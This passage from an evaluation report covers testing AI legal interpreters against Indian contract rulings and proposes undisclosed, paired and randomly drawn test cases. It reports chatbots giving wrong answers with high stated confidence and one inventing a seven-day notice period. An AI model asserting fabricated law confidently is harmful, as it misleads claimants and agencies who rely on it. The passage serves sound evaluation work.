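John and colleagues suggest that the many older judgments in the training data outweigh the new law, though they acknowledge that their test cannot establish the cause. In one of the ten cases, a buyer hired someone else to complete a deal after the seller broke the contract. The amended law requires at least 30 days' written notice before the buyer does this, but Perplexity's answer gave a made-up seven-day period.

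The evidence for a special weakness on amended law is weak. Seven right answers out of ten are consistent with a true accuracy of about 35% to 93%. If the amendment made no difference, at least three of ChatGPT's seven mistakes would still fall among those ten cases by chance about one time in 12. Each system also scored only one point lower on amended law than on the preceding group of ten, which concerned damages and contract terms, so the last group may simply have been harder.

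One of the ten cases also had no settled answer. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, then recalled that judgment in 2024. John and colleagues expected a reliable system to point out the uncertainty, but they wrote a prompt that required a definitive verdict.

The evidence about confidence is stronger because it covers all 60 cases. Each system rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and all 19 of Meta AI's mistakes had a rating of at least 9, as did nine of Perplexity's 14 and four of ChatGPT's seven. The systems were instructed to answer as a senior judge, which may have encouraged confidence, and newer models have superseded GPT-5.2. Still, an agency should test whether an interpreter's stated confidence helps identify its mistakes before relying on it for that purpose. The agency should also report results on amended provisions separately,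 using far more than ten cases.

### Three additions to the fixed set

The agency can add other kinds of cases to its 200 public rulings, and each kind restores a different part of the guarantees the interpreter lacks.

| Addition | What it restores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed cases | A check on whether the interpreter merely fits the known rulings | Keeping them secret and replacing any that leak |
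| Paired cases differing in one fact | Evidence that the outcome depends on the right facts | A lawyer's decision on each new version of the facts |
| Fresh random cases decided by a panel | A limit on the error rate for real claims | Many hours of expert time |

**Undisclosed cases** show whether the public score is too high, because an interpreter that merely fits the public rulings will do much worse on equally difficult undisclosed ones. Secrecy is hard to maintain if the model runs on another company's computers, because the agency has to send that company the facts to run the test. A contract can forbid the company to keep the facts or train on them. Undisclosed cases support an upper limit on the error rate only if the agency chose them at random.

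**Paired cases** usually take the least work. The agency takes the case of the tenant who spent five months caring for her father and changes one fact. The outcome should change if she gave up her lease, but not if she was caring for her mother instead. A model that remembers the ruling or always approves carers will fail the first test. Testing four facts takes only four cases besides the original, much as MC/DC tests each condition in aircraft software separately. The tribunal may have already said in its reasons what would have changed its decision, which saves the lawyer work. Because someone chose which facts to change, the share of pairs that the interpreter gets right is not an estimate of its accuracy on real claims.

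**Fresh random cases** provide that estimate. The agency draws claims at random from those it has recently received, and a panel decides them without seeing the interpreter's answers. To support an error limit of 1%, the interpreter must get all 299 cases right in a sample of 299. If three panel members each spend an hour on every case, the panel's work takes about 900 hours. An interpreter with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 would still fail this test about a quarter of the time, so the agency may prefer a larger sample that allows a few mistakes. The agency also needs new evidence after each update to the interpreter.

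The panel must be more accurate than the limit the agency wants to establish. If the panel gets 1% of cases wrong, it will disagree with a perfect interpreter about three times in 299. The agency should have other experts review every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, because the panel and the interpreter can make the same mistake.

The panel will sometimes be divided because the law is unclear. The agency should report those cases instead of quietly dropping them. If the panel splits on 30 of the 299 and the interpreter matches it on the other 269, the upper limit is about 1.1%. That limit applies only to claims on which such a panel would agree.
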